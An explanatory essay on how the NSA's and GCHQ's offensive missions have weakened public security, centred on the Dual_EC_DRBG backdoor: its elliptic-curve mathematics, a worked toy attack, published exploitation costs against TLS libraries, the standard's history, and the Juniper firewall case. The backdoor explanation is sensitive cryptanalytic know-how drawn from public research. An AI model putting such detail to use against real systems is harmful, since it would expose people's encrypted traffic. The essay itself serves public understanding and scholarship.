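# How security agencies' offensive aims have weakened public security, from cryptography to AI

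## Why does one agency both break codes and protect them?

Signals intelligence, which is intelligence taken from other people's communications and computers, is mainly the work of the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. Each agency has an offensive mission to intercept and decrypt other people's messages and break into their systems. Each also has a defensive mission to protect its own country's systems, and part of that work now shapes the products and methods that companies and private citizens use.

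For most of their history, breaking codes and protecting them did not conflict. In the Second World War the Allies broke Enigma, the German cipher machine, while American troops had orders to destroy their own, SIGABA, before an enemy could capture it. A weakness in Enigma hurt only those who used it. Buchanan, in *Nobody But Us*, traces the present conflict to shared technology. Governments all over the world run the same operating systems, terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else, and a handful of encryption methods protect them all. If an agency finds a hole in Windows and leaves it open to spy on a foreign army, the hole also stays open in its own country's ministries and hospitals. Some interception still avoids this conflict, such as decoding the radio signals of a military that builds its own equipment, but Buchanan judges that it makes up a smaller share than it did a few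 decades ago.

### The two missions on paper

According to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency leads the US government in cryptology, a term it uses for both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It belongs to the Department of War, supports troops in the field, and produces the codes that secure American weapons systems. Its defensive mission is narrower than the public might assume. According to NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, the goal is to prevent and eradicate threats to "U.S. national security systems", and the customers are the military and the government. The services listed there include "combined defense and offense operations".

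The NSA influences everyone else's cryptography through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for the cryptographic standards of federal agencies outside national security, and directed it to use the NSA for "technical advice and assistance". *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) argues that this clause gave the NSA significant control over the standards. NIST's dependence on the NSA had a practical reason. Its predecessor employed no cryptographers when it first asked for proposals for an encryption standard, in 1973.

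In Britain, section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ both missions. It empowers GCHQ to monitor, use or interfere with electronic emissions and equipment, and to obtain information from encrypted material. It also empowers GCHQ to advise the armed forces and the government on cryptography and the protection of information. An amended passage allows GCHQ to advise "the general public" too, in cases it considers appropriate, whereas the NSA's stated goal does not include the public. Since 2017 GCHQ has done much of this defensive work through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

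### Encryption, standards and software flaws

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. It uses an algorithm, which is the method, and a key, which is a number fed into the method. Cryptographers publish the algorithm so that others can look for mistakes, and keep only the key secret. Kostyuk and Landau give the usual test of a strong system, which is that an attacker can do no better than try every possible key. The length of the key then determines how much work an attack takes. A key of *n* bits (binary digits) has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many.

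If both ends use the same key, somebody has to get it from one end to the other, and a shopper and an online shop have never met. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle solved this in 1976 with public-key cryptography, in which each party has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that it never sends. (Mathematicians at GCHQ had found the same idea a few years earlier. The agency classified it, did not see its potential, and the discovery became public only in 1997.)

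In the Diffie-Hellman method, two sides agree openly on a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. One side picks a secret number *a* and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by *p*. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get g^(ab) mod p, from which they derive the key for their conversation. An eavesdropper can see *p*, *g* and the two numbers sent, but if *p* is large and well chosen, nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out *a* or *b* from them.

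The secret numbers must be impossible to guess. Computers get them from a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a short random input into a long sequence that no practical test can tell from true randomness. Anyone who can predict the generator can recompute *a* and read the traffic, however long the key. A rigged generator is also hard to detect. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, by Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, examined Juniper Networks firewalls that used Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator the NSA had designed. It found that nobody could have spotted the tampering from the output, because the output still looked random to everyone without the secret.

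Two computers can communicate only if they carry out exactly the same calculation, so standards bodies specify the details. These bodies include NIST, the American National Standards Institute and the International Organization for Standardization. NIST's cryptographic standards are binding only on US federal agencies outside national security, but companies in the US and abroad also adopt them, so a weakness in one affects systems well beyond the federal government.

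Spies often bypass encryption. An intruder who controls a phone can read a message before the phone encrypts it. To get in, the intruder looks for a flaw in the software and writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never authorised. The software's maker can fix the flaw with a patch, which protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not know about, so no patch exists and even a careful owner has little defence. An agency that finds or buys a zero-day can tell the maker (disclosure) or keep it for its own use (retention). The US government has a formal procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

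### Nobody but us

In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016) argues that an agency cannot keep some users secure and others vulnerable when everybody uses the same products: "Either everyone is more secure, or everyone is more vulnerable." The NSA's answer is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Buchanan describes this approach as trying to secure communications against every form of interception except those so difficult or inaccessible that only the United States can use them. If such weaknesses exist, the United States could exploit them without leaving everyone vulnerable to other attackers.

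Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said publicly that when the agency knows of a flaw, it has to judge who else could use it. If a weakness in encryption still takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit, then in his view the agency is "not ethically or legally compelled to try to patch" it, and may use it to keep Americans safe. His claim covers only weaknesses that are too hard for others to exploit, so it depends heavily on how an agency would know which ones are.

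The clearest way to reserve a weakness for one party is to build in a back door, a hidden weakness that only someone with a secret key can use. In 1993 the NSA openly proposed a version of this with Clipper, an encryption device that also encrypted a copy of each user's key under a key known to the government. Without the government's key, an outsider would have to break the encryption at full strength. This protection ends if the secret gets out, and Checkoway and colleagues found that it may fail even if nobody steals the secret. In Juniper's firewalls, an intruder left the back door in place but changed which key opened it, presumably to one the intruder held.

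Hayden's example depends on rare computing power. Many of the world's Diffie-Hellman systems use the same few primes, and most of the computation in an attack depends only on the prime, so one enormous calculation could open a great many conversations. Buchanan cites an estimate that several hundred million dollars would buy a machine able to crack one such prime a year. Cracking the first prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks (encrypted tunnels that firms use to connect their offices), and cracking a second would open about a fifth of encrypted web traffic. The NSA, whose budget exceeds $10 billion, could afford such a machine, but so could other rich states, and Buchanan notes that foreign intelligence agencies' computing power is hidden.

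The remaining condition is rare skill, where the agency has found a flaw so obscure that it expects no one else to find it. This looks like the weakest of the three. When an attack requires a secret key or a supercomputer, someone can at least calculate how hard it would be for others to carry out. With an obscure flaw, the agency has to estimate the abilities of strangers who hide them, and the estimate must stay true for as long as the flaw remains unfixed. The agency also has to assume that nobody will steal the exploit.

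### Why offence may win inside an agency

An agency that weighs each case honestly may still lean towards offence because of what it can see from its position. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failures do, which applies to governments as well as software companies. Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, in *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, saw a potential conflict of interest in the joint duty to break into foreign systems and secure one's own. In a companion paper, *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, they modelled the choice as a game between nations, each of which can share a flaw to protect itself or keep it for attack. A game suits this choice because the harm from keeping a flaw secret depends on whether a rival has found it too.

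An agency sees the gains from spying directly, and the officials it serves value them. According to NSA documents that Buchanan cites, PRISM, a programme that obtains data from American internet companies by legal demand, contributed to one in every seven of the agency's reports. The president's daily intelligence briefing reportedly cited PRISM material 1,477 times in 2012. PRISM does not depend on software flaws, but it shows how easily an agency can count its intelligence output. Nobody can similarly count the break-ins prevented when a maker fixes a flaw. If the flaw stays open and a criminal uses it, the loss falls on a firm or a hospital that may never learn how the intruder got in, or that an agency had known of the flaw.

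Let *B* be the value of the intelligence from a retained flaw, *L* the loss the whole public can expect from it, and *s* the share of that loss which the agency takes into account. Retaining the flaw benefits the public only if *B* is greater than *L*, but the agency will retain it whenever *B* is greater than *sL*. Suppose *s* is one-tenth, *B* is 20 and *L* is 100. The agency will retain the flaw because 20 is greater than 10, and the country will be 80 worse off, even though no one has acted in bad faith.

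Outsiders cannot say how small *s* is in practice. It is not zero, because the government runs the same software as the public. One NSA employee feared that if a certain Windows exploit got out, the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable. Agencies are also divided internally. David Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, described rival initiatives at every level, to the point where "the NSA cannot agree with itself on these issues". Some evidence from Britain, though, suggests that the wider harms are the ones overlooked. In 2019, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, inspected GCHQ's handling of flaws. The inspectors saw careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing their combined risk.

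### The agencies' case

The agencies reply that *B* is a public good too. Foreign intelligence is supposed to protect the same citizens whose phones have the flaws, and IPCO's *The Equities Process* gives two examples of what a retained flaw can help with: preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people who sexually exploit children. People at risk from these crimes may benefit more from a retained flaw than from a patch. Secrecy makes it harder for the agencies to argue their case, as it does for their critics, because attacks that the police prevented with the help of a zero-day are rarely published as case studies.

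They also say that they disclose far more than people suppose. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it retains some flaws but pointed to a long record of reporting others to the makers. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that his agency had disclosed over 90 per cent of flaws, in remarks reported in Techdirt's *Former NSA Official Argues The Real Problem With Undisclosed Exploits Is Careless End Users*. Schneier objects to such counts, and seems right to, because many flaws are useless for attack and an agency can raise its percentage by disclosing them without giving up anything it could use. The figure would be more informative if it covered only flaws that the agency could have turned into exploits.

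The argument for keeping both missions in one agency is that people who break into systems for a living know which defences fail, and an agency that watches foreign hackers can warn their targets. The NSA puts intelligence about cyber threats first in its list of defensive services. Britain's NCSC was the first national centre to unite government, intelligence agencies and private companies in one organisation, according to the preface to Hannigan (2019), a paper by the GCHQ director who oversaw the centre's creation. A purely civilian body would have to do without some of the spies' knowledge or ask them for it, as NIST had to in the 1970s. A clean separation would therefore have some drawbacks for the public, although the incentive problem remains while the missions are combined.

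### What would count as evidence

To show that an agency put its offensive mission before public security, a critic must establish that the agency created or knew of a weakness in something the public relied on, and that it left the weakness there for the sake of its own operations when it could have fixed it or given warning. Even then, the intelligence gained might have justified keeping the flaw, and a later disaster does not prove otherwise. Outsiders later obtained and published the Windows exploit just mentioned, but Buchanan says that the decision to keep it is hard to evaluate without knowing what the intelligence was worth.

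Deliberate sabotage is easier to judge than the use of existing flaws. The ACLU's *How NSA’s Cyber Sabotage Puts Us All at Risk* distinguishes between exploiting accidental design flaws and inserting intentional ones. An agency can say that a flaw it found was already there, but if it inserts a flaw and then lets the public believe the product is safe, it is using its defensive mission to serve its offensive one.

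Because most of the record is secret, the strength of the evidence varies widely from case to case. A case is a suspicion when an agency had the motive and the means but other explanations remain possible. Juniper's adoption of Dual_EC_DRBG in 2008 is one example. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably behind it, but his evidence shows why the agency would have wanted the change, not that the agency was responsible for it. Juniper denies acting at the NSA's direction, and Checkoway and colleagues say they cannot know whether anyone held the key to the original version.

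A strong inference requires technical facts and documents that fit one explanation much better than its rivals, even though no document records the act itself. The evidence on the Diffie-Hellman attack comes close to this standard. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, two of the researchers who worked out the attack's cost, concluded that it fits what is known of the NSA's large-scale decryption "better than any competing explanation". Their inference is about what the agency can do and doesn't establish what it decided to tell the public.

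A claim is proven only as far as it is supported by an official admission, an authentic internal document, or a finding by somebody with access to the secret files. Papers that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe work to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems. They prove that the programme existed but do not name most of the affected products. A case can also move from suspected to proven. In the 1970s critics suspected that the NSA had shortened the key of the Data Encryption Standard, the first American civilian cipher. Decades later an internal NSA history confirmed that the standard had a 56-bit key because of pressure from the agency, although IBM, the designer, had wanted 64 bits.

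## How did the Dual_EC_DRBG back door work?

Dual_EC_DRBG (the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual_EC) is a pseudorandom number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. Anyone who knows a particular secret number can take a short piece of the generator's output and compute everything it will produce afterwards.

Real protocols publish some of a random number generator's output, which gives an eavesdropper a starting point. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web traffic, opens each connection with a handshake. The server sends some random values unencrypted, so that no two connections are alike, and often picks its secret Diffie-Hellman number at around the same time. It normally takes both from the same generator, so an eavesdropper who can work out the secret number from the public values can compute the connection's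 key. For this reason, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) say in *Dual EC* that the most important design goal for a generator is that nobody can predict its outputs from its other outputs.

### The algorithm

A generator keeps a hidden number called its state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one, and then an output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute its later outputs, so the output calculation must be one-way, meaning easy to do but infeasible to reverse.

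Dual_EC gets its one-way calculation from an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. As in Diffie-Hellman, all the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*. A formula adds any two points on the curve to give a third, and adding a point Q to itself repeatedly gives its multiples 2Q, 3Q and so on. A computer can find sQ quickly even when *s* has nearly 80 digits. Finding *s* from Q and sQ is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a feasible way to solve it on a large, well-chosen curve.

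The standard specifies a curve and two points on it, P and Q. In the version that uses NIST's P-256 curve, the state *s* is a 256-bit number. Writing x() for the first coordinate of a point, each step goes as follows:

1. The new state is s′ = x(sP).
2. The output is x(s′Q) with its top 16 bits removed, which leaves 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

If the user needs more output, the generator repeats both steps starting from s′, so the next state is x(s′P). It uses P to update its state and Q to produce output. Someone who sees an output learns most of x(s′Q), but this doesn't help them find x(s′P) unless they know how P and Q are related.

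### The secret number

Suppose an attacker knows a number *d* such that P = dQ. Once the attacker has the point s′Q, one multiplication gives

d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P

and the first coordinate of s′P is the generator's next state. The attacker never finds out s′ itself and does not need it.

The attacker can easily try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits. About half of these give a number that is not the first coordinate of any point on the curve. For each of the remaining 32,768 or so, the attacker rebuilds the point, multiplies it by *d*, computes what the next output would be, and rules out the guess if this doesn't match the actual next output.

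A designer can obtain *d* by choosing it first and publishing P = dQ. In the standard, however, P was the curve's usual starting point, so the designer could choose only Q. *The basic back door*, a technical guide to the attack, gives the method for that case. The designer picks a random number *e*, publishes Q = eP, and computes *d* as the inverse of *e*, so that *e* times *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number of points on the curve.

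### A worked example

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to do by hand. Let Q = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are (5, 1), (6, 3), (10, 6), (3, 1), (9, 16), (16, 13), (0, 6), (13, 7) and (7, 6). The next nine are the same points in reverse order with *y* replaced by 17 − *y*, so 10Q is (7, 11) and 18Q is (5, 16). The nineteenth multiple acts as zero, and then the cycle begins again. Let the secret be d = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). (A designer who had to start from P would have picked e = 13, because 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves 1 when divided by 19.)

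Without truncation, a generator in state 2 does the following:

- 2P is 6Q, or (16, 13), so the new state is 16.
- 16Q is (10, 11), so the output is 10.
- 16P is 48Q, which is the same as 10Q, or (7, 11), so the next state is 7.
- 7Q is (0, 6), so the next output is 0.

The attacker sees only the 10. Putting x = 10 into the curve equation gives y² = 1022, which leaves 2 when divided by 17, so y is either 6 or 11. Say the attacker picks (10, 6), which is not the point the generator used. Multiplying it by 3 gives (7, 6), whose first coordinate, 7, is the generator's next state. The attacker then computes 7Q and predicts the next output, 0, before the user asks for it. The state after that is 6 and its output is 16, and the attacker can continue for as long as the generator runs on its own.

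Either point works because (10, 6) and (10, 11) are negatives of each other. They have the same first coordinate, and their second coordinates add up to 17, which counts as zero. Multiplying both by the same number gives another pair of negatives, here (7, 6) and (7, 11). The generator uses only the first coordinate, so an attacker needs to try only one point from each pair.

### From a conference talk to real traffic

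Shumow and Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, brought this attack to public attention in August 2007 with a short talk at the Crypto conference, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They did not know *d* for the official points, so they replaced the official Q with one they made from a random number they had chosen. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. This was one full block plus 2 bytes of the next, which they used to eliminate wrong guesses. They stated explicitly in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a back door.

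Their test used raw output from the generator, and it was not obvious that an eavesdropper on a real connection would see enough of it. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, was still making this point in May 2014. In a talk that Bernstein and colleagues quote, he said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover something in real life, and that "No one has done it yet."

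Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014) examined four software libraries that handle TLS connections: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, RSA Security's toolkit; SChannel, which is part of Windows; and the government-certified edition of OpenSSL. Dual_EC was the default generator in both BSAFE libraries but had to be switched on in the other two.

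The researchers replaced Q in each library with a point whose secret they knew, which for BSAFE and Windows meant reverse-engineering the compiled code. They then recorded connections and attacked them as a passive eavesdropper would. The attacks recovered the encrypted text in all four, though OpenSSL needed a repair first. The cost varied enormously:

| Library and situation | Consecutive output bytes visible | Worst-case time on 16 processors | Processors needed to average one second |
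|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31–60 | about 2 seconds | 16 |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| SChannel, earlier handshake also recorded | 28 | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
| SChannel, one handshake only | about 30 | 183 minutes | 106,000 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the clock's microseconds unknown | 32 | about 1 second | 3 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number also unknown | 32 | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

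(The processors in the last column are of a different model from those in the research cluster.)

Most of the variation comes from programming choices that look harmless. BSAFE for C saved leftover random bytes and used them for the next request, so the two random values that the server sends in the clear always contained one complete block and part of another. The eavesdropper did not know where the block began, but there were only 30 places to try. BSAFE for Java revealed only 28 consecutive bytes, so an attacker had to guess 32 missing bits instead of the basic attack's 16, which meant 65,536 times as many guesses. SChannel generated its secret number before the 28-byte value it sent in the clear, so an attacker had to work forward from an earlier handshake or use another public value that SChannel had partly overwritten. But SChannel reused its secret number for two hours, so one successful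 attack was enough to decrypt every connection that relied on that number.

OpenSSL had a bug that shut Dual_EC down as soon as it started, which suggests nobody had ever used it there successfully. The researchers fixed the bug because some company might have quietly fixed it too. OpenSSL also mixed extra data into the state at each request: the time, a counter and the number the operating system gives to a running program. The attacker has to guess any of this data they don't know, and every unknown bit of the counter doubles the work.

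These costs are low for a state. Checkoway and colleagues put the electricity for one attack at between $0.00001 and $1, except in some of the OpenSSL cases. An eavesdropper can also store traffic and decrypt it years later. With certain types of signature, breaking the encryption of a single connection even reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server. The attack on BSAFE for C took less than a minute on an old laptop, according to the team's summary of the study. The secrecy of *d* was therefore the only real barrier, and anyone who stole it would not have needed an intelligence agency's computers.

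The number of exposed connections is much less clear. The researchers collected handshakes from 21.8 million web servers and found 720 with the identifying mark of BSAFE for Java. About 2.7 million appeared to run SChannel, but the scan could not show whether any of them had Dual_EC switched on. BSAFE for C, the easiest target, leaves no recognisable mark by default. The scan also covered only public web servers, so it missed other products that used Dual_EC.

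### Two changes that helped an attacker

Extra data could do more than slow the attack down. In the June 2006 version of the standard it could stop it. The attacker can recover x(s′P), but if the generator mixes new data into s′ before multiplying by P, it ends up in a different state. Guessing the data does not help, because the attacker does not know s′. (If a single request produces more than one block, the attacker can still predict the rest of that request.)

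A revision in March 2007 added one more state update at the end of every request. The revised generator computes x(s′P), which the attacker can recover, before mixing in the extra data, so an attacker who guesses that data can again predict the generator's output. The official reason for the change was to protect the latest output if somebody later stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler and faster change would have given that protection without restoring the back door. None of the attacks in the 2014 study depended on the revision, although the OpenSSL attack nearly did.

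The other change was a proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random, which an NSA employee co-wrote and the US Department of Defense had requested. It makes each side send a longer random value unencrypted, which would give the eavesdropper a complete block and remove the extra 16 bits of guessing that protected BSAFE for Java. The 2014 team found disabled code for it in that library but had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it enabled. Both changes are consistent with a plan to exploit the back door, but their effects alone are not enough to establish why they were proposed, and the team did not try to determine that.

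### Why outsiders cannot prove that the designer kept *d*

A suitable *d* certainly exists for the official points, because the number of points on the curve is prime and P must therefore be a multiple of Q. Outsiders cannot establish whether anybody knows which multiple. On the toy curve they could try all 18 possibilities in a few minutes, but on P-256 the best published methods need about 2¹²⁸ steps. A Q that the designer calculated from a secret *e* looks exactly like a Q picked blindly. Even if outsiders knew that the designer had calculated Q that way, they couldn't tell from the points whether the designer had kept *e* or destroyed it.

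Official testing cannot rule out a back door either. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) notes that validation relies mainly on statistical tests and test vectors (fixed inputs with known correct outputs), neither of which guarantees that the output is pseudorandom. Test vectors can even help preserve the back door, because they check that a library uses the official points. The 2014 researchers had to bypass such checks in Windows and OpenSSL before they could install a different Q.

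Anyone who knows *d* could prove it by publishing the number, because others can check that dQ equals P. Designers who don't know *d* have no comparable way to prove that they don't. *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem*, a companion page to the guide mentioned above, therefore leaves open whether Dual_EC was built with a back door and bases its argument on the fact that the designers could have built one. Evidence that they did has to come from outside the mathematics, such as from the documents that Snowden leaked.

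### Generating new points

The designer could have avoided the suspicion by choosing Q in a way that others could check. One way is to run a published string of text through a hash function (a one-way scrambling of data) and use the result as the first coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody, including the designer, can find *d* without solving the discrete logarithm problem. The official standard used no such method. In a statement quoted in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), NIST later acknowledged that the origins of its default points "were not described".

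Shumow and Ferguson suggested that each copy of the generator create its own random Q, so that no single secret would compromise them all. This works only if users generate Q themselves or can check how it was generated, since a vendor that supplies a new Q may know its *d*. They also suggested removing about half the bits of each output, instead of the 16 that the standard removed. On P-256, an attacker would then have to try about 2¹²⁸ guesses per block, which would make *d* useless in practice.

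The standard included instructions for generating new points verifiably at random, and NIST has said that such points would not have the weakness. But the standard also advised users to keep the official points, "to avoid using potentially weak points", and required them in any product seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic products. A company that generated its own points would have lost the certificate it needed to sell to the government. In 2013, John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors, said of the alternative points: "As far as we know, nobody actually did this."

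## How did Dual_EC become a standard, and what followed?

If nobody replaced the official points, the security of Dual_EC depended on whoever had chosen them. The standard listed two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and Kelsey, as its authors and did not mention the NSA. Kelsey cleared this up in December 2013. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes his slides, which trace the points "ultimately" to the algorithm's designers at the NSA. (Project Bullrun is a website that Bernstein and his colleagues run. They took the name from an NSA programme.)

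### Through ANSI, ISO and NIST

Dual_EC began at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), in a committee that writes standards for banks. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, says the committee began working on random numbers around 1998 and made little progress at first. The work eventually became mainly a government effort by NIST and the NSA, with some help from CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Few academics followed it, because ANSI charges for membership and documents. Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA started there, and at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to avoid early public scrutiny. They may be right, although the banking committee was also where Americans were already working on random numbers.

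ISO had been writing its own standard for random numbers, which did not include Dual_EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's text. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the replacement already contained Dual_EC with the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO accepted the American approach and in 2005 published a standard that included Dual_EC.

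NIST held a public workshop in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of Entrust, a security company, presented Dual_EC. It was far slower than its rivals. Johnson justified this in his slides by claiming that it offered "increased assurance" because its security rested on a single well-studied problem, the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm. NIST posted the draft standard before the workshop, with ANSI's permission, and took it down afterwards.

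### Why the points stayed

In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was, in essence, the public key for some random private key. That private key opens the back door. He added that Q could instead have come from an openly repeatable method, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote ten years later that he hadn't caught why this was significant. His notes on an internal draft suggest why he missed it. He wrote "here's the limit of my competence" where he had to describe the security of generators like Dual_EC, and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". NIST had four cryptographers on its staff when it approved the standard.

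Two members of the ANSI discussions understood the problem already or within three months. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that filed a provisional patent application in January 2005. The application described the back door and warned that "standardizers or implementers" might hold the secret. It covered ways to use the weakness deliberately, such as giving "trusted law enforcement agents" access, and ways to prevent it, such as deriving Q from a hash. It also mentioned the random values that TLS sends unencrypted.

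The filings are weaker evidence of what the NSA knew. The US patent office refers applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, and it sent this one to the Department of Defense in March or April 2005 (the records disagree). Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the back door by April 2005 at the latest. This is a natural inference, since the NSA is the department's cryptographic agency, but the first reply they attribute to the NSA itself, which recommended against keeping the application secret, dates from April 2007. The World Intellectual Property Organization had already published the application online in July 2006, a month after NIST issued its standard.

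Brown and Vanstone apparently did not report the attack to ANSI. Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility public, "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a 2006 paper, and had expected publicity to make the ANSI committee and NIST withdraw the default points. But according to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack to the committee in 2005, two years before his public talk with Shumow.

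The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used them to qualify for federal certification, and it thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST could have met this request by keeping the NSA's Q as an option and recommending a new one with a verifiable origin. Instead, NIST added the instructions for generating new points and the advice not to use them. The 2004 draft already required certified products to use the official points, and nobody changed that rule. Kostyuk and Landau say NIST asked whether someone had corrupted the algorithm and found no evidence of it, when it should have asked whether the algorithm's design made corruption possible.

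Other cryptographers objected that Dual_EC's output was biased. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the bias was measurable. In a May paper, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven improved his attack and called the generator insecure. Discarding many more bits of each output was the obvious remedy, and it would also have closed the back door. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias. Both papers missed the comment deadline of 1 February, but NIST acted on other comments that arrived as late as 31 March, so lateness alone does not explain the decision. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, acknowledged that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify Dual_EC but "left it in."

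NIST had another chance to withdraw the algorithm after the 2007 talk, when Schneier publicly urged people not to use it. NIST kept it because, as it wrote to him, it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers.

### The 2013 reports and the RSA payment

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* published reports based on Snowden's documents. They described Bullrun, the NSA's secret programme for defeating encryption, and the SIGINT Enabling Project, its effort to make commercial products easier to exploit. One of the project's stated aims was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness in a 2006 NIST standard, which two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. The agency had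 privately called pushing that standard through the international standards body "a challenge in finesse". The first article did not name Dual_EC, but no other standard fitted the description, and the *Times* named it a few days later.

Academic cryptographers had assumed since 2007 that no one would use Dual_EC. They now learned from NIST's validation list that dozens of commercial software libraries included it, and that it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default. RSA disputed the story, but its denial was unclear. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that RSA "sort of denies this."

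Even if Reuters was right about the money, RSA may not have known about the back door. Green accepts that the choice could have been innocent, since Dual_EC was a NIST standard. Reuters also reported that RSA's business staff made the decision without its technologists. It is harder to excuse RSA for leaving Dual_EC as the default for six years after the public warning.

Richard George defended the NSA in his 2014 talk by saying it had wanted Dual_EC in the standard for its own use and had expected that "nobody else is gonna use it", because it was ugly and slow. If the agency believed this, it had no obvious reason to pay a leading supplier to make Dual_EC the default. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the payment or on its instruction to Johnson.

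The emails and Kelsey's slides show that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points and, according to Johnson, forbade him to discuss a safer way of choosing Q. Snowden's documents show that the agency had a programme to influence standards and weaken commercial encryption. The link between that programme and this standard comes from the *Times*'s account of the memos. It is an inference that the NSA kept the secret number, and outsiders have seen neither the number nor any particular message that the agency read with it. But the inference is strong. An honest designer might well want to keep the old Q because devices already in service used it, but this wouldn't explain why Johnson had to stay silent about the alternative.

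NIST reopened the standard for comment five days after the September reports and soon issued a bulletin strongly recommending against using Dual_EC. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST published a draft without the algorithm on 21 April 2014 and the final version on 24 June 2015, nine years after Dual_EC became a NIST standard.

### How Juniper's back door changed hands

Juniper added Dual_EC to its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008, in version 6.2 of their operating system, ScreenOS. Companies use these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs). Juniper used its own Q, so the secret for the NSA's official point would not have worked on them. The company has never explained how it generated that Q.

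The firewall was supposed to use Dual_EC only to provide starting values for an older generator, X9.31, whose output would hide Dual_EC's. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* explains why this failed. A routine was supposed to fill a 32-byte area of memory with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, and stop when a counter passed 31. Before it began, a second routine fetched new starting values from Dual_EC, stored them in the same area of memory, and left the same counter at 32. The first routine therefore stopped before producing anything, and the firewall used the 32 raw bytes from Dual_EC that were still in memory. In version 6.1, each routine had its own counter, and X9.31 got new starting values only once in every 10,000 calls. In version 6.2, the routines shared a counter and X9.31 got new starting values at every call, so with the default settings it never ran.

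The same release made the raw output easier to exploit. When two machines set up a VPN connection, each sends a random value called a nonce. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which exposed 30 bytes from a single Dual_EC block, and an attacker needs only about 26. Juniper also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the secret Diffie-Hellman number for the same connection. An eavesdropper who had recorded only one connection could therefore often work forward from the nonce to the secret number and decrypt the traffic. Without advance generation, the attacker would have had to record several connections.

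So many changes that help an attacker look suspicious in one release, but each could be an ordinary design choice or a programming mistake. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made them. According to a 2021 Bloomberg report that Kostyuk and Landau cite, Juniper adopted Dual_EC at the request of the Department of Defense. That request would explain why Juniper used the algorithm, but not why the counter was faulty.

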